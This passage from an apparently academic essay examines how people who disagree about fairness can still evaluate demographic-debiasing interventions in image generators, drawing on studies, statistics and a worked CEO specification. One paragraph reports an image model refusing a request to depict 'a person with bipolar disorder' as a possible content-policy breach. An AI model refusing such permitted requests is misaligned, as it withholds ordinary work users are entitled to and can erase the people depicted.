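*When I say … essentially contested concept* (Bowker, 2026) applies this account to medical education and argues that the field's long search for agreed definitions is largely misdirected. On this view, the lack of an agreed way to settle disputes is not a defect. That is easier to accept in a profession that can keep debating than in a company that has to choose a default. Still, Gallie's argument weakens step 5 by showing how individuals can have good reasons for a verdict even when no verdict binds everyone.

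### Saying which fairness is being measured

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) apply the idea of contested concepts to computer systems. They start from how social scientists measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status. A researcher might use income to measure it, but that would rate an artist with a large fortune and a small income too low, because income captures only part of socioeconomic status.

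Fairness has the same gap, and people also hold different ideas of what it is. Jacobs and Wallach therefore separate arguments over how to measure one idea of fairness from arguments over which idea to measure. They regard the second kind as arguments about values, and count the COMPAS dispute over risk scores among them. In their view, conducting such arguments in mathematical terms hides the choice from the people it affects.

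An argument about measurement can arise even among people who share a target. Suppose two people both want equal shares of light, medium and dark skin, and they compare these sets of pictures:

| | Light | Medium | Dark | Total variation distance | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 43% | 43% | 14% | 19.3 points | 0.056 |
| Set B | 52% | 33% | 15% | 18.7 points | 0.068 |

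Set B is closer to equal shares by total variation distance, but set A is closer by squared errors, which give more weight to large misses. So people who agree on an ideal can still disagree about which of two models comes closer to it.

Jacobs and Wallach report that social scientists in one tradition require a single agreed understanding of an idea before anyone can show that a measurement of it is valid, while those in another ask only that researchers say which understanding they are measuring. Jacobs and Wallach take the second view because many of the things people want to measure are contested and would go unmeasured if researchers waited for agreement.

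The first tradition is the closest thing to an academic defence of step 5, but it concerns whether a number captures an idea, which is a narrower question than whether anyone can judge an intervention. A measurement labelled "distance from equal shares" is not meant to capture all of fairness, so leaving part of fairness out does not make it a bad measurement.

The principle behind step 5 also does badly by its own test. It is a standard for deciding which judgements count, and people don't generally agree on it. Gallie rejects it, and so do Jacobs and Wallach. A defender could apply the principle to moral standards and exempt rules of reasoning, but would then have to explain why only moral standards need everyone's consent. Disagreement about moral standards can't be the reason, since people disagree about rules of reasoning too.

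### Better without best

People may also agree that one result is better than another without agreeing on what would be best. Sen (2008) makes this case in his lecture *The Idea of Justice*, arguing against political philosophers who begin by describing a perfectly just society.

Amartya Sen points out that people can prefer a Picasso to a Dalí without identifying the perfect picture. Similarly, knowing that Everest is the tallest mountain doesn't help anyone compare Kilimanjaro with Mount McKinley. His political example compares the United States with and without health insurance for the 40 million or more people who then lacked it. Neither version would be perfectly just, but one could still be more just than the other.

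Sen also argues that knowing what a perfect society looks like wouldn't tell us how to rank imperfect ones. A society can fall short in several ways at once, and we can't tell from a description of the ideal how much each shortfall matters. Sets A and B above are a small example. He recommends using the comparisons that people can agree on and accepting a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked, which mathematicians call a partial ordering.

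Critics have asked whether Sen's comparative approach amounts to a theory of justice. *On Sen on comparative justice* argues that it doesn't, but that this isn't a flaw, because if values are plural then justice is only one of them. Similarly, an intervention could make a model's pictures fairer and still be a poor idea if it made them ugly. *Against Sen Against Rawls on Justice* questions Sen's case against John Rawls, his main target, but accepts that reasoned reform requires comparing present conditions with achievable alternatives.

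People who disagree about what is fair judge a model's pictures by different standards, so whether they can agree that an intervention made the pictures fairer depends on what the pictures were like before it.

### When a change helps every camp

Suppose 97 percent of a model's original pictures of "a CEO" show men. One camp wants 90 percent, the share at the largest US companies, which is 7 points away. Another wants 50 percent, which is 47 points away. A third wants 100 percent, which is 3 points away, like the survey respondents who chose only the dominant gender. Each camp prefers whichever set of pictures is closer to its own target.

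| Men after the change | Points from 90% (7 before) | Points from 50% (47 before) | Points from 100% (3 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 45 | 5 |
| 90% | 0 | 40 | 10 |
| 85% | 5 | 35 | 15 |
| 83% | 7 | 33 | 17 |
| 70% | 20 | 20 | 30 |

Any result between 83 and 97 percent is closer to both of the first two targets than the original model's 97 percent. The camp that wants 90 percent would see no improvement at 83, which is as far from its target as 97, and would prefer the original model to anything lower. The two camps can therefore agree that a modest correction is an improvement, even though they disagree about the ideal.

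No change satisfies all three camps. Reducing the share of men moves the pictures further from the third camp's target of 100 percent, and increasing it moves them further from the other two targets. In general, a change can bring the pictures closer to every target only if all the targets lie on the same side of the starting point. The change must then be in that direction and less than twice the distance to the nearest target. The nearer of the other two targets is 7 points away, so any reduction of less than 14 points brings the pictures closer to both.

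Models are often more lopsided than the workforce, so people who want equal shares and people who want proportional ones can agree that some changes are improvements. Women made up 0.5 percent of the pilots shown by the ordinary Stable Diffusion XL, compared with about 9 percent of pilots in the US workforce. Any share between 0.5 and 17.5 percent would have been closer to both 9 percent and an even split. In the retrained version, about half the pilots were women, which is far above that range.

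One of the older Stable Diffusion models showed 22 percent women among social workers, compared with 82 percent in the workforce. Any share of women between 22 and 78 percent would have been closer to both an even split and the workforce figure. But three older versions of Stable Diffusion showed 80 to 88 percent men among pilots, which is already between an even split and the workforce's 91 percent, so any change that brings the share closer to one standard moves it further from the other.

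The result extends to several traits. Ann, Ben and Cara, the three voters who couldn't settle on a stable target for women and dark-skinned people, can still agree that some models are bad. If a model showed 5 percent women and 5 percent dark-skinned people, raising both to 12 percent would bring it closer to all three ideals. Ann's distance would fall from 45.3 to 38.1, Ben's from 7.1 to 2.8 and Cara's from 51.5 to 42.0. Plotted on a chart, the three ideals form the corners of a triangle. Some change will bring the model closer to all three whenever it starts outside the triangle, but never when it starts inside.

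Defenders of step 5 can reply that all these comparisons still depend on agreement, though less of it, and don't settle anything in the range where the camps disagree. Whether 70 percent men is better than 90 percent, for example, still depends on whom you ask. This is correct, but defenders who make this reply give up the claim that no verdict is possible before people agree on a standard. The camps at 90 and 50 percent can approve of the same change without sharing a standard.

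Slightly more interventions are acceptable to all sides if people tolerate small departures from their ideal. If people who want 100 percent men accept anything within 10 points, they would not mind a move from 97 to 90 percent, although they would not call it an improvement.

### Verdicts with an "if"

Where the camps disagree, an evaluator can still report how an intervention does by each standard, and everyone can check the results whichever standard they favour. A change from 97 to 70 percent men moves the pictures 27 points closer to an even split, but 13 points further from a target of 90 percent men and 27 points further from a target of 100 percent.

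Nizam and Davis report their results in this way, and such results can still show that a method failed badly. The target was for a third of the pictures of people in high-status jobs to show people with dark skin. Under 2 percent of the original pictures did, compared with 78 percent of those made with the older method EntiGen.

A conditional verdict can evaluate an intervention for people who already have a target. On its own, "the pictures are 20 points from an even split" is a description that even someone who thinks an even split is absurd could accept. For someone who wants an even split, it is also an evaluation, just as "this train is too slow to reach Rome by noon" is all the evaluation a traveller needs if they have to be there by noon. A conditional verdict doesn't help people who hoped the evaluator would tell them which target to have.

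To turn a distance into a pass or a fail, evaluators also need to set a tolerance. Smith and colleagues distinguish between "target fairness", which measures how far a model is from an ideal, and "threshold fairness", which also sets a limit on that distance. They think the first is enough for exploratory research, but that anyone who certifies a model as fair should set the threshold beforehand and allow for sampling error. Most of the studies they reviewed don't do this.

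Suppose the target is 50 percent men with a tolerance of 5 points, and an auditor counts 58 men in 100 pictures. The margin of error is about 10 points either way, so the model's long-run share could easily be 52 or 65 percent, and the auditor can't say whether the model passes. With 2,000 pictures, the margin shrinks to about 2 points, and a share of 58 percent clearly fails. Someone who thinks an even split is the wrong target can accept both findings.

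The main weakness of conditional verdicts is that favorable ones are too easy to get. Every set of pictures is perfect by some standard, so a developer could look at what a model already produces and declare that to be the target. Naming the target before testing prevents this, but it doesn't make the target a good one. If an agency asks for no dark-skinned people and gets none, the intervention still counts as a complete success under a conditional verdict.

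Most people would also want to judge the target itself. Jacobs and Wallach think that, besides stating an idea of fairness and measuring it accurately, evaluators should ask what would follow from using the measurement and whether it would compromise values they wish to uphold. This brings back the disagreement about values, though perhaps not all of it, since people who disagree about how images should depict chief executives may still reject some of the same results.

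### Failures that hardly anyone defends

All four targets concern traits that the prompt leaves open, so none of them justifies ignoring a trait that the user states. Smith and colleagues cite prompts such as "boy feeding woman" that produced images of a woman feeding a boy. An intervention that made such mistakes more common would be worse, whether the person judging it wanted equal shares, workforce shares or only the typical case.

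The agreement is weaker when fulfilling the request might demean someone. In another case from the survey, a user asked for a photo of "a person with bipolar disorder" and was told that the request might break the content policy. One person may see this refusal as erasing people with a common illness, while another may prefer it to a picture of somebody clutching their head. Both can agree that a respectful picture would be better than either, but that doesn't settle what a developer should do when a model can't reliably produce one.

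People also agree that a model shouldn't draw one group badly, with extra limbs or blurred faces. They agree less on whether a flattering picture is a good one, or how many Middle Eastern men should have beards. Even when people agree that a gap in image quality is bad, they don't necessarily accept every way of closing it. If pictures of men score 95 out of 100 for quality and pictures of women score 90, a developer could achieve performance parity by making both score 85, but nobody would want that.

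People who disagree about what is fair can sometimes agree that an intervention made things worse, even when the prompt leaves the trait open. In low-status jobs, the share of people with dark skin was about 48 percent in Nizam and Davis's original pictures and 93 percent in those made with EntiGen. This is further from equal shares, and it strengthens a stereotype that supporters of correction want to weaken. Defending the change would require both an unusual target and a suitable country. A proportional target could justify it only where nearly all such workers have dark skin, and a typical-case target only where most of them do.

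Because people widely agree about obvious mistakes, they can judge whether an intervention was botched even when they disagree about what is fair. That agreement doesn't help them judge whether a careful intervention chose the right share of women. For example, a model that produces ten well-drawn men for "a CEO", and draws women equally well on request, makes no obvious mistakes, but people can still disagree about whether it should show more women.

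### What a plot of fairness against quality can rule out

Developers who have settled on a measure of fairness still have to weigh it against other qualities, such as how well images match the prompt. *A Framework for Benchmarking Fairness-Utility Trade-offs in Text-to-Image Models* (Bochernitsan, Barros and Kupssinskü, 2025) offers a way to discard some model settings without deciding how much each quality matters. A setting can be discarded if another dominates it, meaning the other is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The remaining settings form the Pareto frontier.

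They tested the method on the prompt "The face of a nurse". For each of two debiasing methods, Fair Diffusion and DeCoDi, they tried 50 combinations of settings with 100 pictures each. They also varied the settings of FLUX. For comparison, they made 1,000 pictures with each ordinary model at its default settings. An automatic score, CLIPScore, measured how well the pictures matched the prompt. The fairness score was entropy, which here runs from 0 for a single gender to 1 for an even split. Some of the results were:

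| Model and setting | Match to prompt | Evenness of gender |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, default | 0.230 | 0.09 |
| Fair Diffusion, milder steering | 0.235 | 0.70 |
| Fair Diffusion, stronger steering | 0.234 | 0.95 |
| SDXL, default | 0.236 | 0.06 |
| DeCoDi, best match | 0.240 | 0.37 |
| DeCoDi, most even | 0.225 | 1.00 |
| FLUX, default | 0.225 | 0.00 |

The two Fair Diffusion settings in the table dominated the other 48 and also default Stable Diffusion 1.5, the model Fair Diffusion runs on. Bochernitsan and colleagues see no objective reason to use the default if only those two measures matter. However, they overstate the result for DeCoDi when they write that its whole frontier dominates default SDXL, because three of the six frontier settings match the prompt less well than SDXL does.

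The differences in match are also tiny, and the paper gives no margins of error for them. A bigger problem is that DeCoDi scored best even though its pictures often looked distorted or "cartoonish", while FLUX made much better-looking pictures and scored worse. Bochernitsan and colleagues noticed this and suggest adding image realism as a third measure. Some good-looking models would then no longer be ruled out, because a setting would also have to match their realism to dominate them.

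Such a plot can't show which fairness measure to use, because whoever draws it must first choose one for the axis. Entropy is highest for an even split, so using it assumes that the target is equal representation. It also gives the same score whether 90 percent of the people shown are women or 90 percent are men.

The ranking changes if the target is proportional instead and 88 percent of nurses in the reference population are women. If women were the majority in each set of pictures, the entropy scores imply about 99 percent women for default Stable Diffusion 1.5 (11 points from the target), 81 percent for the milder Fair Diffusion setting (7 points) and 64 percent for the stronger one (24 points). The stronger setting, which had looked like one of the two best, is now further from the target than the default and does worse than the milder setting on both fairness and match to the prompt.

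The milder setting beats the default by both standards, for the same reason that a modest correction pleased both the people who wanted 90 percent men and those who wanted 50 percent. Drawing the plot once for each target can therefore rule out the default for people who want either equal or proportional shares of nurses. Someone who wants every nurse to be a woman would still prefer the default.

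An evaluator could even plot each setting's distance from one target against its distance from the other. For nurses, that would rule out any share of women above 88 percent or below 50. Everything in between would be on the frontier, and that is the range the two camps are arguing about.

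## What would have to be settled before a verdict

A finding that a model's pictures of chief executives are 20 points from an even split leaves readers to decide whether 20 is too many. A company that wants to call its model fair, or an agency that wants to reject an unfair one, needs a yes or a no. That takes ten decisions, which arise in roughly this order:

| Decision | What goes wrong if nobody makes it |
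|---|---|
| Which prompts the test covers | A developer can fix "a CEO" and leave "a chief executive" as it was |
| Which traits and groups count | Equal numbers of men and women can hide the absence of anyone with dark skin |
| Which real population to copy, if any | The same pictures match all US chief executives and miss the Fortune 500 |
| Which target to use | Every set of pictures is perfect by some standard |
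| Which pictures to count together | Male CEOs and female nurses average out to an even split |
| How to measure distance | Two auditors with the same target can rank two models in opposite orders |
| How large a miss is acceptable | A developer can advertise any improvement as success |
| Who or what labels the pictures | An apparent gap may come from the labelling software |
| What takes priority over the target | The software adds variety to the Founding Fathers |
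| Who decides, and when they may revise | The developer can move the target after seeing the results |

The earlier decisions affect the later ones. For example, whether a tolerance of 5 points is generous depends on the number of groups compared and the distance measure.

### An ideal and a rule for passing

Many studies of image generators choose a target but don't say how large a gap from it is acceptable. Smith and colleagues call this target fairness, which names an ideal, and distinguish it from threshold fairness, which adds a rule for passing. They argue that when studies claim success without such a rule, their results are hard to compare, and researchers can present any reduction in the gap as fairness achieved. For example, a method that cut the share of men from 95 to 85 percent could count as a success even if the target was 50 percent.

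The distinction is sometimes hard to apply. Smith and colleagues say in one passage that Fair Diffusion falls just short of threshold fairness because it lacks a concrete cutoff, but in another they list it as an example of threshold fairness. The second description seems more accurate, since Fair Diffusion's developers counted an occupation as fair when 46 to 54 percent of the people shown were women.

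In one of the two studies they consider the clearest examples, Cheng and colleagues set the tolerance as a deadline by which each group has to reappear. Such deadlines can produce odd verdicts. A model that picked men and women by tossing a fair coin would produce its first run of ten men after about 2,000 pictures on average, and so miss a ten-picture deadline. A much longer deadline avoids this, but lets one group fill nearly all the pictures.

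### A test that nine models failed

In the other example, *INFELM* (2025), Jin, Liu and colleagues at TikTok tested nine models, including DALL·E 3 and a version of FLUX, with 246 prompts on sensitive subjects such as work, wealth, crime and beauty. The prompts included "a doctor", "a thief" and "a civilized person". Each model made 100 pictures per prompt, and software sorted the people shown into two genders and five bands of skin tone.

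Jin and colleagues assume that the target should be equal shares, even for pictures of thieves, and don't defend that assumption. A group's share may differ from its target by up to a fifth of that target, so each gender has to make up 40 to 60 percent of the pictures. The overall score is the sum of the gaps for all groups divided by the largest possible sum. A score of 0 is a perfect match, a score of 1 means everyone is in the same group, and a model passes if it scores below 0.2.

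None of the nine models passed for either trait. DALL·E 3 came closest on gender with a score of 0.360, equivalent to a 68 to 32 percent split. The average gender score was 0.639, or about 82 to 18. The best score for skin tone was 0.435. Jin and colleagues give no margins of error, but the scores are so far above the cutoff that chance is unlikely to explain the failures. Even someone who thinks equal shares are the wrong target for images of thieves can agree that all nine models failed this test.

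The cutoff is harder to defend. It comes from the four-fifths rule, a rough test in US employment law for possible discrimination in hiring. As Jin and colleagues state the rule, two groups differ substantially if the smaller count is less than four fifths of the larger. For pictures of men and women, each group would have to make up at least 44.4 percent. A model that showed 42 percent women would fail the rule as stated but pass their version of it.

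For skin tone, the limit for each group and the limit for the overall score can lead to opposite verdicts. Each of the five bands should make up 20 percent of the pictures, give or take 4 points. A model that showed dark skin in only 5 percent of its pictures and split the rest equally among the other four bands would fall far outside that limit, but its overall score of 0.19 would pass.

Jin and colleagues used prompts such as "a female lawyer" to test whether nine models showed the traits named in a prompt, allowing errors in up to a fifth of the pictures. All nine passed for gender, with error rates below 7 percent, but failed for skin tone, with error rates from 49 to 75 percent. The limit seems too loose for gender, since a model could ignore the word "female" in one request out of six and still pass.

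### How many pictures an auditor needs

Suppose an auditor wants to estimate the share of men for one prompt. The number of pictures needed is:

n = z² × p × (1 − p) / e²

Here p is the expected share, e is the margin of error, and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, which means that about 95 in 100 such audits would give a result within the margin of the true share. For a share near 50 percent and a margin of 5 points, n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² = 384.2, so the auditor needs 385 pictures. The auditor would need 97 pictures for a margin of 10 points and 2,401 for a margin of 2 points.

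Many studies use few pictures per prompt. Nizam and Davis made 50 for each occupation and target setting, which gives a margin of error of about 13 percentage points for a group that makes up a third of the pictures. They mostly report averages over ten occupations, or 500 pictures, which lowers the margin to about 4 points. Their data can therefore support a verdict on high-status jobs as a group much better than one on chief executives alone.

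Even with 385 pictures, the margin of error is about 5 points, so an auditor could be confident that a model is within 5 points of an even split only if almost exactly half the pictures fell on each side. With 2,000 pictures, any result between roughly 47 and 53 percent would pass.

*Sample sizes required*, from the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, covers the related problem of testing whether a proportion, such as the share of defective products, equals a stated value. If an auditor used such a test to certify models, biased models would pass more easily when the sample was small. With ten pictures, the usual test rejects an even split only if at least nine people are of the same gender. A model that showed 80 percent men in the long run would still pass about 62 percent of such audits. "No significant difference from the target" is therefore a poor rule for passing,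 and it is safer to require that the whole margin of error fit inside the permitted band.

### Mistakes by the labelling software

Auditors usually use software to label large sets of pictures, and the software makes mistakes. *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared seven automatic methods with human labels on 6,000 pictures from three open models. CLIP, a widely used program that matches pictures with text, recognised 97 percent of the men and 90 percent of the women. Face++, a commercial service, recognised 98 percent of the men but 77 percent of the women.

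The human labellers could not assign a gender in about 12 percent of the pictures, for example because the picture showed several people or only someone's back. Men made up 64 percent of all the pictures but 72 percent of those with a clear gender, so an auditor has to say which total the percentages are based on.

Discarding doubtful pictures can make a measurement of bias less accurate. One version of CLIP keeps only the pictures it classifies with at least 90 percent confidence. It discarded 81 percent of the pictures that humans found clear, and it overstated one model's gender bias by 27 percent. It also ranked the least biased of the three models as the second most biased.

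Unequal error rates also distort a count made in good faith. Suppose that 50 of 100 pictures show men and 50 show women, and that the software correctly classifies 95 percent of the men and 90 percent of the women. On average, it counts 47.5 of the men correctly and mistakes 5 of the women for men, so it reports a balanced set as 52.5 percent men. That 2.5-point error is half of a 5-point tolerance.

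Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, correct for this with a method called CLEAM. Let p be the true share of men, a the chance that the software recognises a man, and b the chance that it recognises a woman. The software's reading, r, combines the men it recognises with the women it mistakes for men:

r = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

CLEAM solves this equation for the true share:

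p = (r − (1 − b)) / (a − (1 − b))

In the example, this gives (0.525 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10) = 0.5, the correct answer. CLEAM also applies the formula to both ends of the 95 percent interval around the average reading. Dividing by 0.85 widens the interval, so a margin of 5 points requires about 530 pictures instead of 385.

Teo and colleagues tested the method on thousands of hand-labelled pictures. Of the faces from StyleGAN2, an older face generator, 64.2 percent were women. One classifier's estimate was 53.2 percent, which CLEAM corrected to 63.6. If the target were an even split with a tolerance of 5 points, StyleGAN2 would have passed on the uncorrected estimate despite being 14 points off. Teo and colleagues also point out that some earlier papers reported relative improvements in fairness of 0.3 to 2.4 percent, while the smallest error the team found in comparable measurements was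 about 5 percent.

The correction is only as reliable as the accuracy figures it uses. If the software actually recognised 85 percent of women and the auditor assumed 90, the corrected figure for a balanced set would still be 52.9 percent men. Teo and colleagues measured accuracy on real photographs of celebrities and found that it was a good guide to accuracy on their generated faces. CLIP recognised 99.8 percent of the women in those photographs, whereas Lyu and colleagues found that it recognised 90 percent in pictures of people at work and in other settings. The two teams may have set up CLIP differently, but the gap suggests that auditors should check accuracy on a hand-labelled sample of images from the model they are testing.

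### What takes priority over the target

A target for open prompts should not apply when the prompt determines who should appear. The software by Cheng and colleagues follows such a rule, but they formally define a prompt as fixing a trait if the model always shows the same group in response. Taken literally, this definition would exempt "a CEO" from correction in any model that always shows men for that prompt, which is where people who want a correction need it most. In practice, the software avoids this problem by asking a language model about the prompt.

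A priority rule should depend on what the prompt means rather than on what the model draws. The rule also needs its own test, because software that varies the people shown for "a CEO" could meet its target while changing prompts it should have left alone.

### A complete specification for "a CEO"

Here is one possible set of answers to all ten questions. It uses a proportional target so that every decision matters, but someone who prefers equal shares could change the target and keep most of the other answers.

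| Decision | Choice |
|---|---|
| Prompts | "a CEO", "a chief executive", "a CEO at a desk", "a friendly CEO" |
| Traits and groups | Apparent gender, as women or men; at most 5% of pictures may be unclear |
| Reference population | All US chief executives in 2023 |
| Target | 69% men and 31% women |
| Unit of counting | 2,000 clear pictures per wording, each from a new session; every wording must pass |
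| Distance | Total variation distance |
| Tolerance | 5 points, or 64 to 74% men; the whole 95% interval must fit |
| Labelling | Software that recognises 95% of men and 90% of women in this model's pictures, with CLEAM's correction |
| Priority | Traits named in the prompt override the target; 98% of 500 test pictures must show them |
| Authority | A panel publishes these rules before the test and may revise them once a year |

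People would have to check the 500 pictures by hand. The software fails to recognize one woman in ten, so even a model that always produced a woman for the prompt "a female CEO" would seem to fail about 10% of the time.

Suppose that the model passes the check on named traits, that few pictures are unclear, and that the main test gives these invented results:

| Wording | Men, raw reading | Men, corrected | 95% interval | Result |
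|---|---|---|---|---|
| a CEO | 69.5% | 70.0% | 67.6–72.4% | Pass |
| a chief executive | 72.5% | 73.5% | 71.2–75.8% | Undecided |
| a CEO at a desk | 80.0% | 82.4% | 80.3–84.4% | Fail |
| a friendly CEO | 54.2% | 52.0% | 49.4–54.6% | Fail |

The model fails because the specification requires every wording to pass. If the specification had pooled the four wordings, the share of men would have been 69.5 percent, half a percentage point from the target, and the model would have passed. The output of real models can vary this much with wording. Teo and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion produced 22.6 percent women for "a photo with the face of one person" and 54.8 percent for "a photo with the face of a person".

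Settling the undecided result with more pictures would be impractical. If the corrected share stayed at 73.5 percent, the auditor would need about 48,000 pictures to be confident that it was below 74 percent. The panel should therefore decide in advance whether an undecided result counts as a pass or a failure. A certificate of fairness might require a clear pass, while a fine for bias might require a clear failure.

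If the target were an even split with the same tolerance, only the wording "a friendly CEO" would pass. The model as a whole would still fail, so people who want the workforce share and people who want equal shares could agree on the verdict, but they would still disagree about how to fix the model.

### Values and conventions

Some of these choices, such as the 95 percent confidence level, are conventions, where it matters more that everyone chooses the same option than which one they choose. Once the auditor knows the tolerance and the software's accuracy, they can calculate the number of pictures and the correction for labelling errors. Statisticians could settle all of this without discussing what a fair picture of a chief executive looks like.

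The target, the list of groups, the reference population and the priority rule depend on values. So does the choice of prompts, since a company that tests only prompts about occupations has decided that whom the model shows for "a thief" matters less. Deciding which pictures to count together means choosing whether to measure what each user sees or what the public sees overall.

Choosing the distance measure, the tolerance and the labelling method is partly a technical matter and partly a question of values. Using a score that lets the share of dark skin fall from 20 to 5 percent means accepting the near absence of one group if the other groups are balanced. A tolerance can't usefully be narrower than the margin of error, but how much wider it should be depends on how much a miss matters. The labelling software's accuracy is a factual question, but whether to count nonbinary people is a question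 of values. Lyu and colleagues and Teo and colleagues count only men and women because of the limits of existing software and data.

If researchers agreed only on the conventions, they could compare results across papers, as Smith and colleagues want, without anybody giving up a preferred target.

### Whose agreement counts

Jin and colleagues developed their prompts with a working group of experts from industry, universities and elsewhere, run by a programme of the Aspen Institute, a US nonprofit. Most studies consult less than this, but the consultation was about the prompts. Jin and colleagues present the equal target as their own assumption, although it probably affected the verdicts more than the exact choice of prompts did.

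A verdict depends on whose views of fairness count. Users have a claim to be consulted because they asked for the pictures, and people in the groups shown or left out have one because the pictures affect how others see them. Viewers also have a claim because they see what other people publish, as do developers, who bear the costs and much of the blame. Consulting everyone affected would mean including almost everyone who looks at a screen, in countries with very different workforces. If only paying customers were asked, many of the people the pictures could harm most would be left out.

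Different people could have more influence over different decisions. Wheelchair users are the best judges of whether a picture of a wheelchair user is demeaning, but they have no special authority over how many pictures of chief executives should show women. A user has a strong claim to decide about a picture that stays on her own screen and a weaker one about an advertisement that millions of people will see. But someone still has to decide how much influence each group gets, and people may disagree about that too.

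### Agreeing on how to decide

People who can't agree on a target might still agree on a way to choose one. Many people accept court rulings and election results they think are wrong, because they accept the institution behind them. If a panel set the target at 69 percent men, someone who wanted 50 percent could still accept 69 as the official standard for judging a model. A procedure can also work better than a one-time agreement when the workforce changes, because the panel can revise the target.

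However, people who expect to dislike the result have a reason to reject the procedure. In the experiments with voting on chatbots and pictures, companies set the agenda, and whoever picks the panel members or the options can influence the outcome. People who disagree about the target may then disagree about how to choose the panel, and a vote on that would need its own rules.

In practice, this regress stops when people reach an institution they already accept. A national standards body might be enough within one country, but it is hard to think of any institution with enough standing for a product used worldwide. The four-fifths rule uses a somewhat arbitrary number, but it carries weight in hiring because US agencies adopted it. It doesn't have that backing when researchers apply it to generated images.

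A fair procedure can also produce a bad target. If a majority voted to show no dark-skinned chief executives, the people left out would have no reason to call the pictures fair just because the votes were counted properly. A procedure is therefore a better substitute for agreement when an agency needs an official rule for buying software than when people want to know whether the rule is just.

### Publishing the target

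Publishing the target doesn't require anyone else's agreement. Nizam and Davis, whose tool records each target, don't claim to know the correct one, and say they aim to make the choice "explicit and auditable". If companies published their targets, a newspaper could pick a product whose target it liked, and critics could argue about a known number instead of guessing at hidden instructions. Disclosure would also answer the complaint that OpenAI changed people's prompts in secret.

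The main objection to publishing a target is that doing so doesn't make a bad target better. The public could see that a company was excluding a group, but disclosure alone gives nobody the power to stop it. Few ordinary users would read the documents, and people who see the finished pictures may never learn that a target existed.

A published target can also be impossible to check. Google's stated aim of showing "a range" of people doesn't include a number. Even Nizam and Davis can't fully check their race-based targets, because their software measures skin tone. A disclosure would be useful only if it covered all ten decisions and the developer published it before the test.

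Companies have little reason to volunteer a full specification. Anyone who prefers a different number can attack an exact target, while a vague promise of diversity is harder to criticise. A large customer, such as a government agency or a stock-photo company, could change this by refusing to consider any model that comes without a full specification, and it could do so without favouring one target over another.
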